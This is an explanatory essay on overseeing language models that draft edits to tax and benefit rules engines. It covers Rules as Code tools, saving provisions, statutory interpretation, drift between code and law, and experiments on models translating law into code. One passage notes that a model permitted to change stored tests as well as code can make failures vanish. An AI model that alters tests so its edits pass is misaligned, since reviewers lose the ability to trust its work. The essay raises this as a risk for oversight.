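# Overseeing language models that edit tax and benefit rules engines

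## Rules engines, the laws behind them and what an edit changes

A rules engine is software that applies legal rules to the facts of a case and returns a result, such as the tax a person owes or the monthly benefit due to a household. Tax authorities, benefit agencies, tax software companies and civic groups that build eligibility calculators all run such engines. An encoding is the executable version of a legal provision, and Rules as Code is the practice of publishing or maintaining legal rules in a form a computer can execute. When the law changes, someone has to change the encodings to match. Language models, which are AI systems that write text and code on request, now draft some of those changes, and people have to decide whether each draft does what the law requires.

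The idea behind Rules as Code is older than the term. In 1958 the French jurist Lucien Mehl described a "consultation machine" that would answer legal questions, and in the 1980s researchers wrote out the British Nationality Act as a logic program. Such expert systems translated existing statutes. In 2018 a New Zealand government team, Better Rules, spent three weeks trying a different approach, in which people from several professions worked out the logic of a rule first and could then write it in both English and software. That team coined the term Rules as Code. In *Cracking the Code*, a report from the OECD's public-sector innovation unit, Mohun and Roberts (2020) argued that a government should publish an official machine-executable version of its rules beside the text, and draft the two together, so that agencies and firms need not each make their own. They knew of no government doing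 this on a large scale, and they left open what legal status the code would have and how anyone would find and correct errors in it.

### From statute to running system

Most encodings are still made the older way. As Mohun and Roberts describe it, lawmakers settle the aim of a rule, legal drafters put it into words, and the legislature adopts the text before it reaches the teams that deliver the service. Those teams interpret it again and write it as software. A business that has to comply with the same rule translates it separately for its own system.

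The chain from statute to code can be long. The main food benefit in the United States is the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) oversees and the states administer. *Benefit Eligibility Rules as Code* (Kennan and Soka, 2022) traces the rules for such benefits from acts of Congress through the federal agency's regulations and policies to the choices left to each state, which may set some eligibility limits itself and may hold waivers from others. State agencies commonly restate these rules in a manual for caseworkers, and a programmer may well work from the manual without reading the statute. Every state writes its own code, as do local governments and nonprofits that offer screening tools. Kennan and Soka observe that this leaves much of the interpretation and accuracy testing to whoever builds the software.

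Testing and release come last. For SNAP systems, USDA requires a state to test the system and then pilot it in live use, and federal officials must approve the results of each stage before the state moves to the next. The pilot must continue until the system is running routinely with the pilot area's full caseload. These requirements come from a 2008 statute, and the rule implementing them, USDA's *Automated Data Processing and Information Retrieval System Requirements*, covers new systems and major changes. A state that only enters a new income limit does not have to go through this process, so it relies on its existing tests and the people who review the edit.

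### What an encoding contains

OpenFisca, a rules engine that began in France, is free software written in Python. Each country's rules are in a separate package built on a common core. Other programs can request calculations through a web interface, as the French benefits simulator Mes Aides did. The same encoded rules can compute one household's entitlement or, with survey data, the cost of a reform across a population, according to Interoperable Europe, the European Commission's catalogue of public-sector software.

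OpenFisca stores parameters, which are values set by law such as rates and income limits, separately from the formulas that use them. According to OpenFisca's *Parameters*, a parameter file can hold a description, a unit, a reference to the legal source, and a list of values, each with the date from which it applies. This effective date often differs from the day the legislature passed the law or the day a programmer changed the file. OpenFisca's tutorial on legislative change sets an invented flat tax on salaries at 20% from 2015, 25% from 2016 and 30% from 2017. A lookup for April 2016 returns 25%, and a lookup for 2022 returns 30% because the latest value applies until someone enters another. Old values remain in the file because agencies have to recalculate old cases.

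Many amendments need only a new line in that list. Others change the calculation itself, and for those the tutorial adds a second formula with its own start date and keeps the earlier one for earlier periods. Its example is a 2017 change that exempts the first 1,000 of salary from the flat tax. The new formula, as printed, mistakenly uses `min` instead of `max`, so it taxes the smaller of zero and the salary minus 1,000 rather than the larger. At the 30% rate, a person earning 2,000 would owe nothing instead of 300, and a person earning 500 would owe minus 150 instead of nothing.

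A stored case with a known answer would expose it. OpenFisca keeps such cases in plain files that list the inputs, the period and the expected output. For the flat tax at 25%, for example, a salary of 2,000 should give a tax of 500. A regression test is a case that someone reruns after each edit to see whether anything else has changed.

A variable, which in OpenFisca is anything the engine calculates, can include a reference to the legislation, as OpenFisca's *Variables* explains. Each value of a parameter can include one too, but the reference is optional in parameter files, so a reviewer may find a number with no link to the legislation. When a tax or benefit ends, the programmer gives its variable an end date. After that date the variable returns a default value without raising an error, so a wrong end date produces an answer that looks normal.

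Statutes also contain exceptions, which fit less neatly into files of dated values. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) works through section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which lets people who sell their home leave the profit out of their taxable income. Paragraph (a) states the general rule that the seller must have owned the home and lived in it for two of the last five years. Paragraph (b)(1) caps the exclusion at $250,000. The next paragraph raises the cap to $500,000 for certain married couples, and a later one withdraws the exclusion from anyone who used it for another sale in the previous two years. Another, for a surviving spouse, refers back to the test for couples and applies it as things stood just before the death. An accurate encoding of paragraph (a) alone would therefore be wrong for many sellers.

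Catala is a programming language that Merigoux and colleagues designed around this pattern of general rule and exception. A lawyer and a programmer work together on a single document that contains both the law and the code, with each passage of code directly under the paragraph it implements. A compiler then translates the code into Python, C or another common language, and Catala's designers have proved parts of that compiler correct. The Catala manual contrasts the language with rules engines because it is a full programming language, but programs written in it do the same job.

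Neither tool removes the need to interpret. *Turning Tax Law into Computer Code* (Merigoux, 2022), a set of slides for a talk, encodes section 121 step by step, first in informal code and then in Catala. The statute requires "2 years or more". The informal version tests for more than two years, which excludes a seller with exactly two. The Catala version tests for at least 730 days, which is one day short of two calendar years when the period includes a 29 February. Whoever encodes the provision has to choose a number of days because the statute doesn't give one, though perhaps nobody would ever litigate the one-day difference.

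### How large the systems are, and why upkeep is expensive

The same slides list the programs that French public bodies use to calculate taxes and benefits.

| What the program calculates | Who runs it | Language | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax | Tax directorate (DGFiP) | M and C | 100,000 |
| Income tax | Tax directorate, second unit | SAS | 50,000 |
| Income tax | Tax directorate, third unit | APL | 30,000 |
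| Housing tax | Tax directorate | C | 10,000 |
| Corporate tax | Tax directorate | Java | 10,000 |
| Social contributions | Contribution collection agency (URSSAF) | SQL | 20,000 |
| Various benefits | Family benefits fund (CNAF) | COBOL | 6,900,000 |
| Unemployment benefit | Employment agency (Pôle Emploi) | Java | 1,300,000 |
| Pensions | Pension fund (CNAV) and others | unknown | unknown |
| Inheritance tax | Notaries | unknown | unknown |

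The tax directorate has three separate income tax programs, each in a different language, so one amendment to the income tax may require three edits that have to agree. The benefit code is much larger, at 6.9 million lines. Line counts in different languages are hard to compare, and a benefit system's total may include a lot of code that handles payments or records and encodes no law. Still, the code is too long for anyone to read through to find out what a new decree affects.

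*A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko, 2020) describes the history of France's income tax program. The French tax directorate designed the M language in 1990 solely for this program. In 1995 it needed to handle calculations that span several years' returns, which M could not express, and it no longer had the expertise to extend the language. Instead, it wrote a separate layer in C around the M rules, which has since grown to 35,000 lines. The M rules themselves filled 92,000 lines in 48 files by 2018. Staff update both parts every year. Some American systems are older. *Information Technology* (2025), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, of the federal systems most in need of replacement, lists two at the Treasury that are 59 and 51 years old. Both run on COBOL and assembly language, which fewer and fewer people know. GAO withheld the systems'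 names, so it is not public whether either one calculates tax.

Age explains only part of the expense. Merigoux puts more weight on the mismatch between how the law and the code are organized. One article of law may correspond to several rules scattered through the program, so when an article is amended, a programmer first has to work out where to change the code. The lawyers involved usually see test cases but never the code. Test cases cover standard situations well but exceptions badly, and they too must be updated when an amendment changes the right answers.

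To encode French housing benefits in Catala, Merigoux's team collected 106 pages of law and wrote 7,000 lines of code. They spent 50 hours programming in lawyer-programmer pairs and another 120 on legal research and miscellaneous programming. They also found that the executive order gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47 and left out a table of parameters. The government corrected both errors in July 2022. The team wrote this encoding from scratch, and an edit to existing code would usually take less time. But an edit could still reproduce an error like the mistyped amount, since a model could copy €459 accurately from the official text and the code would be wrong.

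### How a model proposes an edit

A language model that edits a rules engine does much the same work as a human maintainer. Someone gives it the amended legal text and access to the existing code, sometimes with the agency manual or an explanatory memo. The model searches the code for the parameters and formulas that the amendment affects and drafts a change. It runs the stored tests, revising the change and rerunning them if any fail. It then submits the lines added and removed for review, with a written explanation. This proposed edit takes effect only once the approver, the person or body with authority to put it into force, accepts it and the agency releases the new version. A few teams already work roughly like this.

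Searching through scattered code takes human maintainers a lot of effort, and it is probably the easiest step for a model to speed up. The first step deserves more suspicion, because whoever assembles the legal text for the model decides, perhaps without noticing, which conditions it will see. After an amendment, a test can fail because the edit broke something or because the law changed and the stored answer is out of date. A model that is allowed to change the tests as well as the code can make the failure disappear in either case.

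### An invented benefit and its amendment

For example, a fictional benefit pays a household $600 a month, less 30% of any income above $500, and pays nothing when income exceeds $2,000. A household with an income of $1,900 receives $600 minus 30% of $1,400, which is $180. The legislature then lowers the income limit to $1,800 from 1 October, but households already receiving the benefit keep the old limit until their next review.

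That last clause is a saving provision, which keeps the old rule in force for some people or cases after an amendment. Legislatures often use such clauses. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Application, saving and transitional provisions* (2025), written by Australia's official drafters for the civil servants who instruct them, gives the example of a law that replaces permits with licences. The new law might treat each existing permit as a licence, or it might let existing permits continue under the old law, which leaves two regimes in force at once. A rules engine must then apply both and determine which one governs a given case.

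Before the amendment, the encoding might look like this. The notation resembles a simplified form of *RAC (Rules as Code)*, Rules Foundation's open-source format for tax and benefit rules, and the years are invented.

```
income_limit:
    from 2020-01-01: 2000

benefit:
    from 2020-01-01:
        if income > income_limit: 0
        else: 600 - 0.30 * max(income - 500, 0)
```

The model reads the amendment, finds the parameter and adds one line to it:

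```
income_limit:
    from 2020-01-01: 2000
    from 2026-10-01: 1800
```

The new amount and date are right, and the old value is still there for earlier months, as OpenFisca's tutorial recommends. A new applicant with an income of $1,900 now correctly gets nothing. But a household already receiving the benefit on that income also gets nothing, when it should still get $180 a month. If its next review falls on 1 April, it will have lost $1,080 by then. Every continuing recipient with an income above $1,800 and up to $2,000 is similarly affected, losing between $150 and $210 a month.

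An edit that carried out the whole amendment would keep the new line and change the formula as well:

```
limit_for_household:
    from 2020-01-01: income_limit
    from 2026-10-01:
        if on_benefit_30_september and not reviewed_since: 2000
        else: income_limit

benefit:
    from 2020-01-01:
        if income > limit_for_household: 0
        else: 600 - 0.30 * max(income - 500, 0)
```

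From 1 October the limit depends on the household as well as the date, so a dated list of values cannot hold it, even though the amendment reads like a change to one number. The engine also needs two facts that the old formula never used: whether the household was receiving the benefit on 30 September, and whether anyone has reviewed its case since. If the agency keeps those facts in another system, the edit becomes a larger job than planned. A reviewer who looks only at the lines the model changed will see one correct added line and miss the mistake, which is in the formula the model left unchanged.

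The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a US budget law enacted in July 2025, changed several SNAP rules on different schedules. USDA's *SNAP Provisions of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025* (2025) sets out when states had to apply each change. One provision narrowed the group of households that can claim a standard allowance for heating and cooling costs because they receive energy assistance. It took effect on enactment, 4 July. States had to apply it to new applicants at once, but for households already in the program they could wait until recertification, SNAP's periodic review. USDA (2025) set the same timing for new limits on which noncitizens qualify. Changes to the exceptions from SNAP's work requirement applied to current participants as soon as the state had screened them. New adjustments for household size in the maximum benefit began on 1 October.

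The energy rule differs from the invented benefit in two ways. First, USDA told states to apply it to current households at recertification "at a minimum", so a state could move sooner and households had no guarantee of keeping the old rule. Second, the delay did not come from the statute. According to USDA, the provision took effect at once, and the later date for current households came from the department's memo, which carries a notice that guidance generally lacks the force of law. A model given only the section of the statute and its effective date would have had no reason to write separate rules for new and current households. USDA issued the memo on 4 September, two months after the provision took effect, so a state that edited its code on the day of enactment had to work without the memo.

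## How an edit can depart from the statute

The edit to the invented benefit underpaid people because it dropped the saving provision, although the amount and date were right. An edit can go wrong in several other ways. The examples below use the same benefit, whose income limit falls from $2,000 to $1,800 on 1 October, and add details to the law where necessary.

| Departure | Example |
|---|---|
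| Wrong value | The edit sets the new limit at $1,080. |
| Wrong date | The new limit starts on 10 January, because someone read "1/10" in the American order. |
| Lost exception or saving provision | Current recipients lose the old limit before their next review. |
| Wrong scope | The amendment covers only households without children, and the edit lowers the limit for everyone. |
| Ambiguity settled silently | The law does not define "income", and the edit counts income before tax without telling anyone. |
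| Discretion turned into a fixed rule | An official "may" waive the limit in cases of hardship, and the code never waives it. |
| Side effect on another provision | A school meals scheme uses the same parameter, so children lose meals although the law on meals is unchanged. |

A reviewer with the amendment at hand can check a value fairly easily. Dates are harder to check because a rule's end date often comes from a different text than its start date. *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger, 2025) shows a model's draft of a French housing benefit provision beside the version that lawyers and programmers had written in Catala. Both apply an amount of €8,181 from 1 January 2023, but the human version stops before 1 October and the model's runs to the end of December. Another generated passage has no end date and lacks the marker that made the provision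 an exception to the rule for mainland France. The model's task was to encode a provision from its text, but an annual update involves the same kind of dates.

An edit can also settle an ambiguity in the statute. This is a different sort of fault, because the code may well return an answer that a court would accept. The programmer has made a choice that the law left open, and nothing in the code marks it as a choice. *Isomorphism and Legal Knowledge Based Systems* (Bench-Capon and Coenen, 1992) gives the bare form of a common case, in which a person qualifies if he is "Q or R and S". A drafter can leave the grouping of these conditions open in English, but a programmer has to choose one. Suppose a benefit goes to anyone who is disabled or over 65 and lives alone. A disabled person who lives with family qualifies if "lives alone" applies only to the over-65s, but not if it applies to everyone.

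### Words, purpose and settled readings

Whether any of these is a departure depends on what the statute requires, and lawyers have more than one way of deciding that. An edit could follow the statute's words, its purpose, or the reading the agency or the courts have settled on. These usually lead to the same code, but they did not for an American tax credit for health insurance.

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 gave the credit to people who bought insurance through "an Exchange established by the State", an exchange being a marketplace for insurance policies. Many states declined to set one up, so the federal government ran one for them. Read literally, the provision gave people in those states nothing. The Internal Revenue Service issued a regulation that gave them the credit anyway. In code, the whole dispute is one condition:

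```
# the words alone
eligible if exchange_run_by == "state"

# the tax agency's regulation
eligible if exchange_run_by in ["state", "federal"]
```

In *King v. Burwell* (2015), the US Supreme Court voted six to three for the broader condition. The majority conceded that the literal argument was strong but found the phrase ambiguous in context. It reasoned that Congress had passed the Act to improve insurance markets and would not have written a rule likely to ruin them in states without their own exchange. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in dissent that a federal exchange is plainly not one established by a state, and that Congress, not the Court, should repair the drafting.

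Lawyers have long disagreed about whether judges should follow a statute's wording or its purpose. Textualists, of whom Scalia was the best known, hold that judges should apply the meaning the words had for a reasonable reader when the legislature passed them. They argue that a legislature has no single intention to find, because its hundreds of members voted for different reasons, and that a strangely worded clause may have been needed to reach a compromise, which a judge would undo by "correcting" it. Purposivists reply that legislators pass laws to solve problems and cannot foresee every case, so a judge who applies the words against their evident aim defeats what the legislators were doing. Both camps say they are being faithful to the legislature, so an instruction to "implement the intent of the statute" leaves the model to choose between the two approaches.

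The settled reading can also differ from the statute's text, as it did in USDA's memo on the SNAP energy rule. The agency would have accepted a state's program whether it applied the statute's date to everyone or the memo's later date to current households. Agency readings have become less secure in the United States since 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that courts should no longer defer to an agency's interpretation merely because a statute is ambiguous.

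Sometimes a statute's wording doesn't settle its meaning. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiles, 2026) cites a 2017 case in which a missing comma in Maine's overtime law decided an appeal, and a dairy paid its drivers $5 million to settle. The law denied overtime to workers engaged in a list of activities that ended with "packing for shipment or distribution" of food. The drivers distributed food but didn't pack it, so they had a claim only if the phrase meant packing alone and didn't list distribution as a separate activity. The court found both readings possible and chose the one that favored the workers, since the law existed to protect them. The legislature later repunctuated the list with semicolons, which made distribution a separate item but would have looked like a typographical correction to anyone updating a payroll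 program.

For most edits, the sensible standard is the settled reading of the statute, where there is one, because an agency's programmer has no authority to overrule the agency's lawyers or a court. If there is no settled reading, the standard is the statute's wording. The statute's purpose is more useful for spotting edits that need review. If an edit produces a result that nobody can imagine the legislature wanting, someone should ask a lawyer before releasing it.

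### Open texture and the British Nationality Act

Programmers cannot settle in advance how to read some provisions. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the term "open texture" for the way a legal word can apply clearly to some cases and leave others undecided. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but may or may not cover a child's electric scooter. Tax and benefit law has many such words, including "reasonable", "genuine" and "good cause".

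*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes a well-known attempt by a group at Imperial College London to encode a statute. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into roughly 500 rules for Prolog, a programming language based on logic. She did this in two months in 1983, without expert legal help. Each rule has a conclusion and a list of conditions. For example, a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force is a citizen if a parent was a citizen or settled there at the time. The program replaces each defined term with its definition until it reaches facts the user must supply, such as a date of birth.

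Phrases such as "good character" appear only at that lowest level. The group left them as conditions, so the program could answer that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character, and a person would decide whether he is. It treated official discretion similarly. The Act lets the Secretary of State treat a period of twelve months as six years in special circumstances, so the encoding has one rule for the ordinary case and another that applies only if the Secretary of State has decided that it should. Replacing either condition with a calculation, such as "no convictions in ten years" for good character, would save a caseworker some time but depart from the Act.

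A provision that looks precise caused the harder problem. The Act treats a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog treats a statement as false if it can't prove it. If a program uses that convention throughout, it finds no qualifying parent, because nobody knows who the parents are. It takes this as showing that the child has no qualifying parent and refuses citizenship, which is the reverse of what the Act provides. Sergot and colleagues avoided this by applying the exclusion only after someone has identified both parents. Any benefit system that turns a blank field into a zero or a "no" can make the same mistake.

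Philip Leith, a legal scholar who had trained in computing, attacked legal expert systems in a 1986 paper and again in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (2010). In the later paper, he argues that the builders of these systems assumed there was a core of agreed law that only had to be written down. They took this from Hart, who thought most law was settled, with doubt only at the margins. In Leith's view, a legal position takes shape against an opposing one, and its meaning shifts with the facts, the judge and the money at stake. He finds it ludicrous to imagine two parties presenting a judge with rival printouts. Leith and a colleague had interviewed barristers, one of whom said that the choice of judge made a difference in all but very few cases.

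Part of the reply is in the original article, where Sergot and colleagues wrote that they had not attempted to simulate legal reasoning. They wanted to apply rules mechanically to individual cases, and they chose this Act because it was new, fairly self-contained and still free of case law. They also found that citizenship under it depends mostly on concrete facts, such as where and when a person was born. Moreover, barristers see the cases that people thought worth fighting over, while a benefit office decides thousands of claims in which nobody disputes what the rule means. A rule such as an income limit of $1,800 leaves very little room for interpretation.

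Leith's criticism still applies to maintaining an encoding. An encoding records one reading of the statute at one time, and a court can replace that reading without changing the statute's text. A maintainer who watches only for amendments will miss the new reading.

### Code that mirrors the statute

If nobody can settle every reading of a statute in advance, it helps to know which code is based on which provision. Isomorphism, the principle that an encoding should mirror the structure of the legal text, is meant to make this possible. Bench-Capon and Coenen ask that every item in the code derive from one self-contained unit of the source. A long section may become several rules if the programming language requires it, but no rule should merge several sections.

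Bench-Capon and Gordon, in *Isomorphism and Argumentation*, use pensionable age to show the benefit of code that follows the statute's structure. Suppose one section defines pensionable age and a dozen others use it. If a programmer copied the definition into all twelve rules, an amendment that equalizes the age for men and women would require changing every copy. If the code defines it once, only that definition has to change. This structure also helps a reviewer check a proposed edit, since an amendment to one section should change the code for that section, and a change anywhere else needs a reason.

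Bench-Capon and Coenen were building a system to help staff at British Coal, the state mining company, handle compensation claims. They expected it to need up to 100 updates in a typical year. Up to 20 of these would come from secondary legislation, and the rest from as many as 25 court judgments, 10 technical instructions, 15 changes of company policy and 30 changes in such things as medical opinion. They acknowledged that their case for isomorphism rested on argument and one encouraging project, and that only experiments could settle it.

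Marek Sergot objected to making code mirror the structure of a statute. He argued that legislatures patch statutes so often that some no longer have a sensible structure, and code that mirrors them will be just as muddled. Bench-Capon and Coenen answered that the legislature will make its next amendment to the muddled text. A programmer who tidies up that text in code has to reinterpret all of it at every amendment, and the lawyers who check the code will no longer recognize it. Their answer seems right for code that has to last.

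They also advised that the code should mirror the departmental manual when officials work from it and think about the law in its terms, as British social security officials often did. The drawbacks are that an update has to wait for the revised manual, and that any mistake in the manual passes into the code with a valid reference attached.

Isomorphism also works badly where one provision of the law affects many others. Sergot and colleagues had already written many rules that referred to a person's parent when they reached section 47 of the Act, under which a child born outside marriage becomes legitimate if the parents later marry. The Act counts a man as the father only of his legitimate children, so whether he was a child's parent now depended on the date, and every rule with "parent" among its conditions had to change. They wrote that, with hundreds of rules in place, it was largely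 luck whether a change would be easy. The school meals example has the opposite problem, because a shared definition automatically applies an amendment everywhere the definition is used, including places where a saving provision was supposed to exclude it.

Encodings that match a statute section by section can still differ in how they handle its exceptions. Bench-Capon and Gordon encoded a fragment of German family law in three such ways. One section obliges close relatives to support each other, and others release a person who, for example, cannot afford it. In the first encoding, each section is a separate argument for or against the obligation. In the second, the exceptions switch the general rule off. In the third, routine exceptions such as lack of means switch it off, while hardship and the needy relative's own misconduct are arguments for an official or a judge to weigh. None of the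 encodings establishes that a man must support his relative if he cannot afford to, but they produce different explanations for him and suggest different office procedures. The first would fit a procedure in which every close relative receives a notice of obligation with four grounds for appeal. An edit that converted one style into another could leave every stored answer unchanged and still alter who has to raise an exception and prove it.

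### Drift

The German example suggests that a statute can have more than one correct encoding. Some differ only in style, while others give different results in cases that the law leaves open, such as whether to round a payment up or down.

An encoding has drifted if it is not one of the encodings that the law permits on the date it is in use. Drift can result from an edit, or from a legislature or court changing the law while the code stays the same. One measure of drift is the number of cases in which the encoding gives a result that the law forbids, and another is the amount of money involved.

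Checking answers one at a time can miss a departure from the statute, because choices that are each acceptable alone may conflict. Suppose one benefit stops "one month" after 1 October and another starts at the same point. If the code counts 30 days for the first benefit and a calendar month for the second, a claimant gets neither on 31 October. A court might have accepted either way of counting if the agency had used it for both.

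A series of small edits can also leave the set without anyone noticing which edit did it. Suppose the law on the invented benefit tells the agency to average a household's income over a recent period of up to three months, and the code uses one month. Payroll data often arrive late, so an edit lengthens the period to two months. A later edit lengthens it to three for the same reason, and another lengthens it to four. Each edit adds one month to the previous version, and by the last one the reviewer has already approved the same change twice. The fourth month exceeds the legal limit, but the reviewer can see that only by checking the edit against the law.

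Suppose a household earned $1,700 in the earliest of the last four months and $500 in each of the three since. Its average income over the last one, two or three months is $500, so it receives the full $600. Over four months, the average is $800 and the payment falls to $510. A regression test based on this household passes after the first two edits and fails after the third. But a reviewer who expects a longer averaging period to change some payments may update the stored answer, and the test will then fail if someone corrects the mistake.

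Reviewers have to compare each edit with the current law, including any new judgments and guidance, rather than with the first version, because the law may have changed since then. This takes longer than reading the changed lines, which is presumably why people skip it.

### What changes when a model drafts the edits

People made all of these mistakes long before language models existed, but with a model, edits arrive faster and in greater numbers. If reviewers have the same hours as before, each edit gets less of their attention, and the easiest way to save time is to compare the new code with the old code rather than with the statute. More edits also create more chances for an encoding to drift from the statute.

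A model can draft an edit the afternoon a law passes, well before any guidance like the SNAP memo comes out. Human programmers were slow enough that the guidance sometimes reached them first. A draft written that early has to fill gaps in the law with guesses, and somebody has to remember to revisit it when the guidance arrives.

Models also write fluent explanations, which can reveal assumptions such as "I have assumed income before tax" but can also disagree with the code. Wiles had GPT-4, a model from 2023, translate four English rules into a formal language. Three of the translations ran and looked correct but encoded the wrong rule. In one of these, the code imposed an obligation on the wrong people while the comments described the right outcome. Four rules and an old model are not enough to estimate today's error rates, but the mismatch shows why reviewers need to check the code as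 well as the explanation.

A single model, given the same instructions each time, may also misread a recurring phrase the same way wherever it occurs, whereas different programmers tend to misread different provisions. Suppose 200 provisions use the phrase, and the chance of misreading it in any one of them is 1%. If the errors are independent, about two provisions will be wrong. If one misreading governs them all, there is a 99% chance that none will be wrong and a 1% chance that all 200 will be. The expected number of errors is two either way, but an agency can correct two wrong provisions far more easily than 200.

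Sampling catches an error more easily when the model has misread a phrase the same way in many provisions. If two provisions in 200 are wrong, a reviewer who checks ten at random has about a 10% chance of including at least one of them. Checking a single provision is enough if all 200 are wrong, provided the reviewer reads the phrase correctly. A second copy of the same model may misread the phrase in the same way, and tests the model wrote may be based on the same misreading, so either check could miss the error.

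## Experiments on models that turn legal text into code

Several drafts from one model can agree and still be wrong, as happened in the experiment closest to a maintainer's work. In *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models*, Gogani-Khiabani, Dewangan and colleagues (2025) proposed that a model should read the US tax agency's publications for the new year, work out what has to change in last year's program, and merge the changes, but they tested only a small part of this.

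### Updating last year's tax program

The task was to calculate federal income tax for 2021. The simplest version covered only the tax brackets, the bands of income taxed at each rate. A second version added the standard deduction, a fixed amount that most taxpayers subtract from their income, which is larger for people who are blind or over 65. A third also included the Earned Income Tax Credit, a credit for low-income workers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each wrote ten candidate programs per version, once from scratch and once by editing a working program for 2020. The researchers ranked the candidates and checked their answers against a correct program. The table shows how many answers out of 100 the top-ranked candidate got right.

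| What the program covers | GPT-3.5, from scratch | GPT-3.5, editing 2020 code | GPT-4, from scratch | GPT-4, editing 2020 code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Brackets and deduction | 1 | 21 | 45 | 51 |
| Brackets, deduction and credit | 2 | 56 | 43 | 48 |

Last year's code helped GPT-3.5 a lot and GPT-4 only a little. Both models could replace one set of brackets with another, but adding the deduction cut GPT-4's score by about half. GPT-3.5 did better on the hardest task than on the middle one, which is hard to explain and suggests that individual scores are weak evidence.

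The task was easier than a maintainer's. The prompt supplied the 2021 figures and, for the version with deductions, named the two tables in the code that needed updating. The models did not have to find the change in a long publication or the affected lines in a large program.

Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues combined two scores to choose among the ten candidates. One measured how closely a candidate's text resembled the old code and the new tax rules. The other measured agreement. They ran all ten candidates on random taxpayers, treated the most common answer as correct, and counted how often each candidate gave it. When GPT-4 edited the program with deductions, its four top candidates gave the most common answer every time, but each was right in 51 cases out of 100. The resemblance score did no better at separating good code from bad. A candidate that paired tax brackets with the wrong rates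 and counted the deduction for blindness twice scored 0.972, while a correct candidate scored 0.977.

GPT-4's top candidates were always within 7% of the correct tax, which the researchers took as a sign that the logic was mostly sound and needed small repairs. But 7% of a $5,000 tax bill is $350, and a program that is slightly wrong for half of all taxpayers may be harder to catch than one that is very wrong for a few.

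Most of the difficulties the paper describes concern checking whether a draft is right. Testing needs an oracle, an independent source of correct answers, and tax software seldom has one. Real tax returns are private, and working out the correct tax for an invented person takes legal and accounting expertise. Accuracy falls as provisions interact. Even when a test exposes a fault, it takes further work to turn the failure into an instruction that leads the model to a correct repair. People also have trouble with these updates. In earlier tests of OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program maintained by volunteers, the group found that the program left out some of the conditions for claiming credits.

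The experiments ran in late 2023 and early 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. The researchers reported that by the time the paper appeared, even small models could accurately put new values into existing Python code, but they gave no figures. The group has since built Synedrion, a system that tests and repairs its own drafts.

### Writing encodings from the text of the law

Most other experiments start from the legal text, with no existing code. Researchers at Georgetown University published four of them in March 2025 as *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, on the rules for SNAP and Medicaid, the US health insurance program for people with low incomes. They asked chatbots about eligibility and had models summarize policy documents, turn the documents into structured rules, and write eligibility code. The models did better when the policy was simple and the prompt was detailed,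 and the researchers concluded that people have to review the output.

Lorenzo and colleagues tested models on translating French law into Catala, the language that places each piece of code under the provision it implements. They used 591 provisions, mostly on benefits, that lawyers and programmers had already encoded, and set aside 89 for testing. Each model received the text of a provision and the definitions its code would need, and wrote the Catala code. GPT-4.1, which had probably never seen the language, produced grammatically valid code for 2.2% of the test provisions with no examples, 46.1% with one example and 88.8% with sixteen. Smaller open models did slightly better after further training on the Catala examples, and the best reached 93.3%.

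Valid syntax means only that the code follows the grammar of the programming language. The other scores measured how closely the generated code resembled the human version in its characters, its structure or the way values pass between variables. The researchers did not run the code on a household's details to check the amount it calculated. They left that testing to later work because the few tests available for the Catala programs covered whole programs rather than single provisions.

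One of their samples shows why this matters. The text was an article of a French housing order that lists the flat-rate deductions used to calculate rent assistance: €4,870 for a single person, €6,977 for a couple, and so on up to €9,816 for a household with six dependants, plus €323 for each further dependant. A note above it says that the provisions apply to benefits due from 1 July 2022. The best of the open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, copied every amount correctly and worked out that a household with seven dependants gets €9,816 plus one lot of €323. It also took the right start date from the note. In simplified form, the two versions differ like this:

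```
# written by people
from 2022-07-01 to 2022-12-31: single person 4870, couple 6977, ...

# written by the model
from 2022-07-01 to 2023-09-30: single person 4870, couple 6977, ...
```

The correct end date was not in the text. An order that sets an amount does not usually say when a later order will replace it, so the people who wrote the human version must have found the date elsewhere. The model guessed, possibly based on its training examples, since other parts of the Catala housing code use 1 October 2023 as a boundary.

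The guess keeps the old deductions in force for nine months too long. In Catala, if someone has also encoded the new deductions from January 2023, the program stops with an error because two definitions apply to the same household. Otherwise, it keeps using the 2022 deductions with no error. OpenFisca would avoid the problem in most cases, since each value there lasts until the next one starts. An agency using Catala could get a similar result by also giving the model the later order, or by telling it to leave the end date open and flag it for a person to check.

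This wrong encoding, which kept old amounts in force for nine months, scored 95.0 out of 100 on CodeBLEU, a standard measure of resemblance between two pieces of code. Another sample, on the French minimum wage, was correct but scored lower, at 91.9. It wrote the end of the period as "up to and including 30 April" where the human version had "before 1 May".

In a third sample, the entire text was one sentence setting the hourly minimum wage in Mayotte, a French island territory, at €8.70. The human version applied that wage from May 2023 until the end of the year, but the model applied it from January to April.

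A fourth shows that the human-written code can be doubtful too. Under the article, people who sublet part of their home lose their housing assistance unless the subtenant is under thirty or is an elderly or disabled adult with a particular kind of contract. The model's code left out the exception and was not valid Catala. But the human code, as printed, tests whether the subtenant is over thirty. That reverses the exception for young people, unless the function it calls does the opposite of what its name suggests. If the exception is reversed, a model that got the rule right would have lost points.

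The researchers shuffled the provisions before choosing the 89 for testing, which may also have inflated the models' scores. A model could train on next year's version of a provision and be tested on this year's, whereas a maintainer can only copy from earlier years' code.

### Running the code, and declining to answer

Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, did run the code. They used SARA, a public set of invented cases about nine sections of the US tax code. SARA's creators had edited those sections to remove ambiguities and outside references. A hundred of the cases require calculating how much tax someone owes. The researchers counted an answer as right only if it matched the correct amount to the nearest dollar.

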